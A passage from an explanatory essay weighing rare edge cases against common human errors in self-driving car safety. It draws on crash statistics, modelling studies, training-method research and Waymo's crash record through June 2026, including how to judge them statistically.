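The heavy-tail calculation counts failures without estimating how many are fatal. Suppose a car meets a surprise it can't handle once every 100,000 miles. If one in 1,000 of these surprises kills someone, they cause a death every 100 million miles, which is about the total rate for human drivers. If only one in 100,000 kills someone, they cause a death every 10 billion miles, about 1 per cent of the human rate, and engineers should probably worry more about other risks.

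Koopman's calculation doesn't estimate this fraction. He argues that a rare event still needs attention if it could be severe, and that a harmless outcome may just be luck, which "doesn't scale". His argument is a good reason to investigate near misses, but it doesn't show that rare events cause most of the harm.

His comparison of severe crashes to lottery jackpots has a similar gap. Severe crashes are rare per mile, but they can have common causes, such as a drunk driver at a junction. Based on the AAA Foundation's estimate, debris crashes cause only about 0.2 per cent of US road deaths. That figure is for human drivers, though, and a self-driving car that can't recognise debris might do much worse.

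Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each situation by the harm it could do. Their formula adds up P(x) × w(x) for every situation x with too few examples, where P(x) is the situation's probability and w(x) is the potential harm. This is the right quantity to estimate, but someone still has to choose w(x) for situations that nobody has seen.

### Whether one response can cover many kinds

The arithmetic also assumes that every kind of event needs its own fix, but slowing down or stopping is often a reasonable response to many different problems. If one general safeguard worked in 90 per cent of surprises, the car that faces 10,000 rare kinds of event would fail once in a million miles instead of once in 100,000. Without it, engineers would have to fix 9,000 kinds separately to get the same result.

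People rely on this kind of safeguard. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down because something felt wrong. He then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see. He had slowed down before he knew about the leash, which he would otherwise have driven into.

In a 2018 talk, Koopman proposed a version for machines, which he called a "doer/checker" pair. The doer is the complex learned software that drives. The checker is simpler conventional software that defines which states are unsafe and triggers a safety response if the car enters one. Engineers can then concentrate their most rigorous work on the checker. Shladover likewise wants explicit safety rules alongside machine learning.

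But a checker can act only on what the car has perceived. Koopman listed ways to assure the safety of control and planning software, but for machine-learned perception he put only question marks. Learned software also tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so the car may not slow down when it should.

Stopping can be dangerous, for example in a fast motorway lane or on a railway crossing. It also works badly when many cars stop at once. Marcus describes ten driverless cars that lost contact with their control centre in August 2023 and stalled in the middle of a busy street. A general response such as stopping can greatly reduce the risk from rare events, but only if the car recognises that something is wrong and has a safe place to stop.

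### Whether newer models generalise

A fix may also help with events that engineers did not design it for. If each fix covered 49 related kinds of event as well as its target, 100 fixes would remove 5,000 of the 10,000 kinds, and failures would fall by half instead of 1 per cent. Engineers hope that newer models will learn general lessons, such as that people near a stopped ambulance may step into the road, instead of memorising individual scenes.

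Olson, of May Mobility, told Tech Brew in February 2026 that trying to collect every edge case is like playing Pokémon. He argued that cars need to reason, as new drivers can after about six hours of lessons. He also thinks general vision models can already handle many strange objects. That view and Marcus's concession about rain and snow suggest that some edge cases are becoming easier for cars to handle.

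The evidence on complicated scenes is less encouraging. In the German test of long-tail driving, even the best model scored only about half the available marks. Waymo's Thirumalai told Axios in August 2026 that even the best models, with trillions of parameters, "still hallucinate". Koopman expects artificially generated training scenes to help with unusual combinations but not to be enough. He also cites a school district's attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses, after which the cars still did not do so reliably.

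## The argument that common human errors should come first

People already die on the road, mostly in crashes that involve common human errors, so some people argue that companies and regulators should judge a self-driving car by how many ordinary crashes it prevents. They accept that a tested car will still sometimes misread a strange object, but they think that delaying its release until it never does would lead to more deaths than it would prevent.

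### What figures in most road deaths

In 2023, 40,901 people died on US roads, according to NHTSA. Crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 per cent killed 12,429 of them (30 per cent). Crashes involving speeding killed 11,775 (29 per cent), and crashes involving distraction killed 3,275 (8 per cent). The distraction figure is probably too low, because police often can't tell whether a driver was looking at a phone. About half of the car occupants who died were not wearing seat belts.

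These shares overlap, because a drunk driver may also be speeding and unbelted. They also show only that a factor was present, not that it caused the crash. Even so, alcohol is involved in about 170 times as many deaths as road debris is, based on the AAA Foundation's estimate of 72 debris deaths a year.

A driverless car has no driver to get drunk or text, and it keeps to the speed limit if its makers program it to. It has these advantages from its first day on the road, even before anyone has trained it to recognise rare hazards such as a mattress in its lane. Not wearing a seat belt makes a crash deadlier but doesn't cause it, and a robotaxi helps with that only if it won't move until its passengers buckle up.

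### A walker in the fog

One way to state the argument is that engineers who concentrate on unusual cases may get stuck at a local maximum, like a walker in thick fog trying to reach the highest point in a mountain range. The walker can feel only the slope underfoot, and so keeps stepping uphill until every step leads down, then stops, even though a much higher peak may stand across the valley.

Engineers who make one small change at a time, and keep only the changes that help, can miss a better design that requires two changes at once. Suppose that a car follows other vehicles closely and brakes hard for anything unfamiliar, which helps it pass tests with mattresses and balls. It has 3.0 crashes per million miles. If the engineers only lengthen its following distance, the rate rises to 3.2, because other drivers cut into the gap and set off the hard braking. If they only soften the braking,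 the rate rises to 3.3, because the gaps are too short for gentle stops. Making both changes would cut the rate to 2.2, but the engineers would reject each one after testing it alone.

The engineers may also be measuring the wrong thing. If they score the car by how many unusual tests it passes, it could get the best possible score while ordinary crashes stay the same or increase. They could fix this by scoring the car on harm, but to escape a local maximum they would have to try large changes, even when small steps in the same direction make things worse. Both problems are plausible, but the invented figures only illustrate how a company could get stuck, and no published evidence establishes that one has.

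### The 94 per cent statistic

Companies and officials have often supported the argument by claiming that human error causes 94 per cent of crashes. The number comes from a short paper that NHTSA published in 2015, based on a survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators gave each crash one "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent. They assigned it to a driver in 94 per cent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 per cent and to the road or weather in 2 per cent. They could not determine the critical reason in the rest.

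The paper warned readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of the crash. It is often just the last failure in a chain of events, a point that Land Line's *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent* also attributes to the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Suppose a driver crashes while pulling out at a junction where a hedge hides fast traffic. The survey would probably record a driver error, but cutting the hedge, lowering the speed limit or building a roundabout could each have prevented the crash. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, publicly criticised the Department of Transportation in 2022 for using the figure, because it draws attention away from roads and vehicles.

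The statistic also doesn't show how many crashes a self-driving car would prevent. A hedge that blocks a driver's view also blocks a camera's. Replacing the driver doesn't remove human error either, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, because people also make mistakes when they write the software. Those mistakes are harder to deal with because they stay hidden until something triggers them.

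### How many crashes better perception would prevent

IIHS made a more careful estimate in 2020. Its researchers sorted drivers' mistakes in more than 5,000 crashes from the same federal survey into five groups: sensing and perceiving, predicting, planning and deciding, carrying out a manoeuvre, and incapacitation. The first group includes distraction and poor visibility as well as failing to recognise a hazard in time. Misjudging a gap in traffic is a prediction error.

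The researchers then imagined that every vehicle on the road drove itself. They assumed that these vehicles would prevent every crash that resulted only from a perception error or involved an incapacitated driver. Perception errors alone accounted for 24 per cent of crashes and incapacitation for 10 per cent, according to AASHTO Journal's *Study*. The combined 34 per cent is the basis for the warning in IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) that self-driving cars might prevent only about a third of crashes if they "drive too much like people".

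Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group of self-driving companies and researchers, objected that the cars would also obey traffic law. Fudzilla's *Self driving cars will only stop a third of US crashes* reports that the group read the study's numbers as showing that 72 per cent of crashes were avoidable if the cars also prevented speeding and other violations. The additional 38 percentage points depend on how companies program their cars. IIHS wanted companies to put safety ahead of speed and convenience, so the two sides disagreed more about what companies would choose to do than about what was possible.

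The industry's assumption is fairly realistic for a robotaxi that keeps to the speed limit, but less so if carmakers sell self-driving cars to people who want to keep up with faster traffic. Neither percentage accounts for new kinds of crash that self-driving cars might cause, which is the main concern of people who put rare events first. Both percentages are also for roads with no human drivers left, so the benefit would be smaller for many years.

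These estimates still support part of the case for putting common errors first. If a company's cars speed or follow too closely, correcting that could prevent far more crashes than training them to handle sofas in the road. It may also be much easier, because the company can change how the cars drive without discovering anything new about the road.

### What waiting for a nearly perfect car would cost

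A second form of the argument concerns when to allow self-driving cars on the road at all. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, asked how many lives a country would lose by waiting for perfect cars. RAND, a research organisation, describes in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* how two of its staff, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, tried to answer him.

Kalra and Groves's report, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), uses a computer model of road deaths over time to compare policies. The first policy allows self-driving cars to be sold once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. The others wait until the cars are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Nobody knew how quickly the cars would improve or how many people would buy them, so the researchers ran the model under 500 sets of assumptions about introduction, adoption and improvement, according to RAND's *Estimating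 the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*.

Over 15 years, early deployment saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of the conditions tested. Over 30 years, waiting led at best to a similar number of deaths, and in some cases to more than half a million additional deaths. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* puts the benefit of early deployment at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

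Such large savings can come almost entirely from faster development, rather than from the early cars themselves. Suppose that 36,000 people a year die on the roads. If self-driving cars cover a tenth of all miles and are 10 per cent safer than human drivers, they save 360 lives a year, or 3,600 in a decade. Now suppose that experience with these cars on the road speeds up development, so that cars which are 90 per cent safer and cover half of all miles arrive five years sooner. That saves 16,200 lives a year for five years, or 81,000 in total.

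The result therefore depends heavily on whether selling cars early makes them improve faster. It could, because a larger fleet encounters more rare events. But wide deployment brings less benefit if a company can learn nearly as much from simulation or from a smaller fleet with trained staff on board. It could even do harm. If a few shocking crashes led to a ban that delayed the better cars by five years, the ban would cause the same 81,000 deaths. People who mainly care about total deaths therefore have a reason to care about rare events too, since a bizarre failure may provoke more anger than an ordinary crash.

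It is also hard to tell when a car has become 10 per cent safer. Human drivers kill one person about every 98 million miles. A company would need about 24 billion miles of driving to have even a 50 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that a car's death rate is 10 per cent lower. Waymo's present fleet would take about 120 years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company could detect a change in them sooner, but a car that causes fewer injuries does not necessarily cause fewer deaths.

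The average driver is also a low standard. If about 30 per cent of deaths involve drunk drivers, who account for only a small share of miles, then sober drivers have a death rate roughly 30 per cent below average. A car that only just met the first policy's standard would be nearly 30 per cent more dangerous than a sober driver (0.9 divided by 0.7). Someone who rode in it instead of driving drunk would be much safer, but a careful driver who switched to it would be at greater risk, even if total deaths fell.

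Another objection concerns consent. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, by the security researcher Schneier (2025), quotes a critic who compares self-driving cars to a new cancer drug. If the drug harms someone in a trial, its maker can't avoid regulation by pointing out that people would have died of cancer anyway. Schneier finds both this argument and the statistical one compelling. The comparison is a good reason to require supervised trials and public reporting, but a weaker reason to wait for near-perfection, because regulators approve drugs that sometimes kill patients if the benefits are large enough. However, unlike patients who agree to take a drug, pedestrians never agreed to share the street with driverless cars.

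### Why human failures should count for less

People who favour early deployment also ask why anyone should prefer human failures to mechanical ones. They argue that a death is just as bad whether a car's software misread an object or a human driver was slow to react, drunk or distracted. They add that for every crash caused by a software error, it is easy to find crashes caused by human failures.

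This is a strong argument against rejecting a safer car because its remaining crashes look strange. But it assumes that the car is safer overall, and the usual reply is that strange events are common enough that a car must handle them to be even as safe as a sober driver. Good results on easy roads don't prove that a car is safer overall. Tesla's early safety figures for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, came mostly from highways, where human drivers also have fewer crashes per mile.

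The second part of the reply is that handling only the easy cases still leaves a car needing a driver. John Wentworth's *Value of the Long Tail* (2020) draws on his experience of trying to automate mortgage approvals. One house had a roof repair under way, and another still had an ex-spouse on the title. No single problem was very common, but most loans had at least one. If there are 50 possible problems and each affects 2 per cent of loans, about 64 per cent of loans have at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Once a person had to look at a loan, the company could no longer offer an instant decision and lost most of the benefit of automation.

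The follow-up *What's Hard About Long Tails?* applies this to cars. If a human has to prevent an accident on one trip in 100, the car provides very little of the value of a fully self-driving one, because nobody knows in advance which trip it will be and the driver has to watch the road on all 100.

Wentworth is writing about economic value, and a car can save lives without replacing its driver. Automatic emergency braking, for example, can stop a car when the driver is looking at a phone. But as long as the car needs a driver, that driver can still be drunk, tired or distracted when they have to take over from the software. Removing the most common human errors completely requires removing the driver, which requires software that can handle enough rare events to drive without a human.

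According to this reply, driver assistance is itself the local maximum. Waymo similarly describes it as a "false summit". Suppose a car needs help once every 100 miles, and its driver, who expects this, misses 1 per cent of those moments. The car then gets into trouble once every 10,000 miles. If engineers improve the software until it needs help only once every 1,000 miles, and the driver gets bored and misses 20 per cent of those moments, the car would get into trouble once every 5,000 miles, twice as often as before the improvement.

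A company developing automated cars can keep the driver busy and accept limited automation, or it can build a car that needs no driver. A car between these two, which drives itself but still needs a person to supervise, can be dangerous because that person may stop paying attention. The safety driver in Tempe, for example, was watching a television show before the crash.

Wentworth also notes that having one person oversee many tasks can get around the problem. He thought this would not work for cars because a human would have to react too quickly. Waymo's remote assistance partly avoids this difficulty because the car makes urgent decisions itself and staff answer only questions that can wait.

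### Whether training for rare cases makes ordinary driving worse

So far, both sides have assumed a trade-off between work on rare events and work on common ones. This trade-off can occur inside a neural network, because training adjusts the same internal numbers for every kind of scene. A change that improves predictions of a rare movement can make predictions of ordinary ones less accurate.

Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, compared ways of training software to predict where people and vehicles will go. In one test, which used recordings of pedestrians, the software used 3.2 seconds of each person's movement to predict several possible paths for the next 4.8 seconds. The researchers measured the distance between the end of the best path and the person's real position at that moment. They reported results separately for the 1 per cent of cases that were hardest for a baseline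 model and for the easiest 95 per cent.

| Training method | Final error, hardest 1% | Final error, easiest 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.54 m | 0.26 m |
| Show rare examples more often | 2.17 m | 0.41 m |
| Give rare examples more weight | 2.47 m | 0.26 m |
| SAIL | 1.69 m | 0.25 m |

Showing rare examples more often cut the error on the hardest cases by 15 per cent but raised it on ordinary ones by 58 per cent. Across all cases, the error rose from 0.32 to 0.47 metres. Giving rare examples more weight did not raise the overall error, but it hardly helped either.

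SAIL, the researchers' own method, did much better. It scores each recorded movement by how hard it is to predict, how close it comes to a collision and how complex it is, and uses those scores to help the network learn what difficult cases have in common. On ordinary cases, however, its error was 0.17 metres when averaged over the whole path instead of measured at its end, compared with 0.14 for standard training. Rao and colleagues attribute this to their method's extra emphasis on difficult cases. A three-centimetre difference is unlikely to matter much on the road, though the test did not measure crashes.

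Rao and colleagues also found that the hardest cases to predict were rarely the most dangerous. In recordings from cars, they compared the 5 per cent of cases with the largest prediction errors to the 5 per cent with the highest collision risk. Only 1.4 per cent of the cases in either group were in both, which is less than would be expected by chance. The predictions were still less accurate on average for the riskiest cases than for the rest. But a company that chooses training cases only by prediction error could miss most of the situations in which people are likely to get hurt.

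*M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found almost no trade-off in a different task, detecting lorries that carry large trees. From behind, the branches hide nearly the whole vehicle, so it looks more like a hedge. The researchers had found fewer than five recordings of such a lorry in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving.

They first trained a video generator on ordinary traffic, then adapted it on an equal mix of those few recordings and ordinary ones. The adapted generator could place a tree-carrying lorry in new scenes. They used it to make 500 ten-second clips, added these to 50,000 real clips and trained the detector on the whole set. The share of marked lorries the detector found in the test rose from 1.0 per cent without the artificial clips to 69.7 per cent with them. Its average precision on ordinary objects was 66.7 per cent without the clips and 66.8 with them.

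This is an impressive result for one kind of vehicle, but the test was small. The detector went from finding one of 99 marked examples to finding 69. Those examples probably show only a few different lorries, because the researchers had so few recordings. The researchers also did not report how often the new detector mistook a real hedge for a lorry.

The method may be hard to extend to the whole long tail. Fixing the 10,000 rare kinds of event in the heavy-tail calculation this way would take 5 million artificial clips, 100 times the number of real ones. Ordinary performance might get worse if artificial scenes made up 99 per cent of the training data instead of 1 per cent.

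The two studies tested different tasks, so they can't show which training method is better in general. Together they show that whether training for rare cases harms ordinary performance depends on how engineers do it. Some work improves how a car handles both rare cases and ordinary driving. Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red lights, is an edge case. A child near a road is one of the most ordinary hazards, so software that learns to detect this child despite the lights has improved at a common task.

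Other trade-offs are harder to train away, because extra caution brings more false alarms and delay. Companies also have limited money and staff.

### Where the next investment should go

An invented example shows how a company or government might spend a limited budget. Human drivers cause roughly 1,000 deaths in every 100 billion miles. Suppose that each death has one main cause and that the budget covers only one of three projects. The first reduces drink-driving, speeding and distraction, for example with speed limiters and devices that stop a drunk driver from starting the car. The second helps cars judge gaps and give way. The third helps them handle rare events, and is three times as effective at its task as the others are at theirs.

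| Main cause | Reduction if funded | Deaths, human drivers | Lives saved | Deaths, driverless cars | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink, speeding, distraction | 20% | 600 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Misjudged gaps, failure to yield | 20% | 350 | 70 | 100 | 20 |
| Rare or unfamiliar events | 60% | 50 | 30 | 200 | 120 |
| Total | | 1,000 | | 300 | |

For human drivers, the first project is best. It saves 120 lives, four times as many as the project on rare events, because it applies to a much larger group of deaths.

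The driverless car never drinks, texts or speeds, so the first project does not make it safer. It is also better than people at judging gaps. But it handles unfamiliar events four times as badly as people do, and these now cause two-thirds of its deaths. The project on rare events is now the best investment, saving 120 lives compared with 20 for the project on gaps, even though the car is much safer than a human driver overall.

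The second result holds even if the car handles rare events as well as people do. Those events would then cause 50 deaths, and the third project would still save 30 lives. The project on gaps would be the better choice only if rare events caused fewer than about 33 deaths, or if the work on rare events were much less than 60 per cent effective, which is possible if each kind of event needs its own fix.

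The table leaves out deaths that other drivers cause. A drunk driver can still hit a driverless car, so reducing drink-driving would keep saving lives as long as people drive. A government responsible for all traffic might therefore choose the first project and a robotaxi company the third, and both could be right.

Replacing human drivers with the driverless car saves 700 lives, nearly six times as many as any single project does. Rare events account for 200 deaths with the driverless car, and it would still be safer than people if they caused any number below 900. So a company's cars can save lives before they can handle every rare event, but the company needs good evidence that deaths from these events are below that limit.

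The calculation also depends on whether work on rare events delays the launch. Suppose that the cars would drive 100 billion miles a year, and that the company waits a year to finish this work. During that year, 700 more people die than if the cars had launched at once. The improved cars then save 120 more lives a year than the original ones would have, so making up the loss takes nearly six years. If the company could instead launch at once and add the improvement a year later in a software update, waiting would lead to 700 more deaths and prevent none, because the improved cars would be on the road from the second year either way.

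## Testing the arguments against crash records

The death counts in that calculation were invented, but robotaxi companies now have real crash records. If common human errors such as drunk driving, texting and speeding cause most of the harm, self-driving cars should crash far less than people do, even if they still misread odd objects. If safety depends mainly on rare events, failures in those events should cancel out much of the benefit of avoiding human errors. Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to test these predictions for injuries, but not for deaths.

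### How to compare a fleet with human drivers

Comparing the crash rates of robotaxis and human drivers requires only crash and mileage totals for each group, but making the two sets of figures comparable is difficult.

Crash rates depend on where people drive. Waymo builds its human benchmark from police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Suppose people have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 downtown, and drive the same distance in both, for an average of 4. If robotaxis do 80 per cent of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5.2 (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2).

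Many crashes also go unreported. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes, while robotaxi companies have to report even minor crashes to the agency. Waymo therefore divides the police count of injury crashes by 0.68 to estimate the total. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent, instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

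A subtler mistake is to compare a rate of crashed vehicles with a rate of crashes. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either driver, but it would appear twice as dangerous compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both robotaxis and human drivers, which raises the national human rate for 2022 from 1.9 crashes to 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

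The last step is to allow for chance, since a fleet can have more or fewer crashes than its long-run average. Waymo uses the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of separate events, to calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval around each rate. The interval is wide when the fleet has had few crashes, no matter how many miles the human drivers have covered.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

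By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo announced the results on 24 September, and its data page still showed them in late November. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes, and include crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
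|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three is a small count, and a fleet with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 serious crashes over this distance could plausibly have had three. The true reduction could therefore be between about 85 and 99 per cent, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

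The previous release, Waymo's *From the road* (2026), covers about 220 million miles to the end of March and also implies about three serious crashes. Waymo's cars therefore seem to have driven another 50 million miles without a serious crash, while average human drivers would have had about eight over that distance. The count could still rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it can't get the police report in time.

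Waymo also announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. This estimate assumes one injured person for each of the 841 extra injury crashes that average drivers would have had compared with Waymo's cars.

### Which crashes have fallen most

Waymo also breaks down injury crashes by type. These are the main ones:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
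|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following another collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Intersections account for nearly half of the reduction (389 of 841 crashes). People typically crash there because they fail to yield, run a red light or misjudge a gap. Single-vehicle crashes, which often involve speed, alcohol or fatigue, have almost disappeared. Eric Teoh, a statistician at IIHS, told Claims Journal (2026) that Waymo's cars don't get distracted or drunk "and to our knowledge, they don't speed". This pattern is consistent with most of the benefit coming from the removal of common human errors.

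Front-to-rear crashes have fallen by only half, and now make up 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes. A self-driving car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front but has little control over the driver behind. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) separated the two cases in *Rise of the machines*, using an earlier set of crashes. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often. The 40 per cent figure is uncertain because its confidence interval just includes no difference, but it gives no sign that false alarms and sudden braking cause Waymo's cars to be hit from behind more often than human-driven cars.

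The table can't show how many crashes came from rare events, because it sorts crashes by how the vehicles collided, not by what caused the crash. If a car swerved around a mattress and hit a wall, the table would count that as a single-vehicle crash, just as it would if the driver had fallen asleep and hit the wall.

The totals still limit how much harm rare events could have caused. Even if rare events caused all three serious crashes, the rate would be one per 90 million miles, or one per 31 million at the top of the uncertainty range. Human drivers on the same streets have a serious crash from any cause about once every 4.7 million miles. The limit applies only to conditions the cars have already met. It is little help in estimating the risk from a defect that a storm might trigger in 500 cars at once, because such an event could be absent from the record for years and then cause many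 crashes in an hour.

### Why deaths remain unsettled

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. A short calculation shows how many miles a company would need for such a result if its cars had killed nobody.

Suppose that fatal crashes happen at an average rate of r per mile. In n miles, the expected number is rn, and the probability of having none is

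(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this probability to 5 per cent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

If a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash, its fatal crash rate is below 3/n per mile, with 95 per cent confidence. After 100 million miles, that limit would be 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the death rate for human drivers.

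The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used an equivalent formula. The US traffic death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 mph would have needed about 12.5 years to drive that far. Waymo has now driven almost exactly that distance, and at its current pace could drive it again in under a year and a half.

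But the rule applies only if there have been no fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the crash still counts. The human benchmark includes drivers who were hit while waiting at a light, so leaving out such crashes only for Waymo would bias the comparison.

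Each fatal crash raises the number of miles needed. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes confidence limits for zero to ten fatal crashes and criticises earlier models for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for such small counts. With the Poisson distribution, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 after one fatal crash, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

The answer also depends on the benchmark. RAND's rate covers deaths on all American roads, while Teoh and colleagues' data cover human drivers involved in fatal crashes on surface streets in four of Waymo's areas. There were 4,895 such drivers in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

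| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to beat 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed to beat 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

At the local benchmark rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles Waymo had driven by June. Waymo had at most about three, because its count of about three serious crashes includes fatal ones. The difference from the benchmark would be statistically significant if Waymo had one fatal crash, but not quite if it had two. The benchmark also includes motorcycles and lorries, which tilts the comparison somewhat in Waymo's favour. The evidence so far points towards fewer deaths, but one or two crashes could change whether the difference is significant.

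Measuring the death rate precisely would take much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating it to within 20 per cent would require about 8.8 billion miles of driving, over which about 96 deaths would occur at the human rate. Waymo's present fleet would need about 44 years to drive that far, and longer to record that many deaths if its cars are safer than human drivers. For now, Waymo points to its serious-injury figures, its cars being less prone to speeding and impairment, and simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes.

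### Independent analysis and insurance claims

Most published analysis of Waymo's crashes comes from Waymo. Five Waymo employees wrote *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), which contains the company's newest benchmarks for human drivers. Waymo has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data, but Quartz reports that critics still want more independent evaluations.

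The best independent check so far is a study by Teoh and colleagues, published in July 2026 by the insurer-funded IIHS. They read the robotaxi companies' descriptions of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people had failed to report. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents on private property and cases in which a person was driving. Of the remaining 736, they judged 159 serious enough to report, including doubtful cases. Waymo's cars had been driving without a human in 64 of those 159.

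Teoh and colleagues found that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent below that of human drivers, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, almost the same as the 82 per cent Waymo itself reported. This agreement is impressive because the two methods produce very different rates. Waymo compares 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with a benchmark of 3.77, while Teoh and colleagues compare 0.28 with 1.49.

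The results for individual cities are less consistent. Teoh and colleagues found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 3 per cent more in Austin, where Waymo had only just started. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistent police reporting. In Teoh and colleagues' data, injuries occurred in 53 per cent of human drivers' reported crashes in San Francisco but only 29 per cent in Phoenix, as one would expect if San Francisco's police recorded fewer minor crashes. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76 per cent lower than human drivers'.

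The study was not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash descriptions. Deciding which crashes to count was also subjective, though at least two researchers had to agree on each one. Some categories had too few crashes to be useful. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more per mile than human drivers, but the confidence interval ran from 62 per cent fewer to nearly four times as many.

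Insurance claims offer another check, since they don't depend on police reports. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare claims against Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers. In the first study, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 per cent fewer claims for property damage and no claims for bodily injury. The second study covered 25 million miles and found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury.

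The second study also compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which tend to have better safety features. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent, so newer vehicles explain very little of Waymo's advantage. Claims show who had to pay as well as who crashed, and they support the view that Waymo's cars seldom cause the crashes they are in. But Waymo took part in both studies, so they are less independent than the work by Teoh and colleagues.

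### What the averages leave out

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in five metropolitan areas with hardly any snow. Scanlon and colleagues have prepared a benchmark for freeways, but Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to use it. Regulators have acted without a freeway comparison. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after incidents that involved no collisions.

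Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so data from old miles may not tell us much about the current cars. Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly pool data from different versions of a technology, that splitting the data would make each result less certain, and that it assesses every new release separately before using it. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but it could hide a bad update. At Waymo's current mileage, an update that made serious crashes ten times as likely for two weeks would probably add only about one crash to the total.

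Reimer also objects to calling the cars autonomous when remote staff help them. Waymo answers that remote assistance has been part of the design from the start and that an outside auditor found its programme in line with industry best practice. The crash record measures the safety of the cars and staff together, which is the right measure for someone deciding whether to allow the service. It doesn't show how safe the software would be without help, which matters to the argument about rare events because cars are most likely to request help during them.

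Some of the reduction in injuries comes from cars driving empty. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, and 25 of those 31 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 with passengers. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, and the large drop in pedestrian injuries can't be explained by empty cars either.

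Critics also say that the human benchmark is too low because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. This matters less because the gap between Waymo's cars and average drivers is so large. If careful drivers had half as many serious crashes as average ones, Waymo's cars would still have had about 90 per cent fewer than careful drivers.

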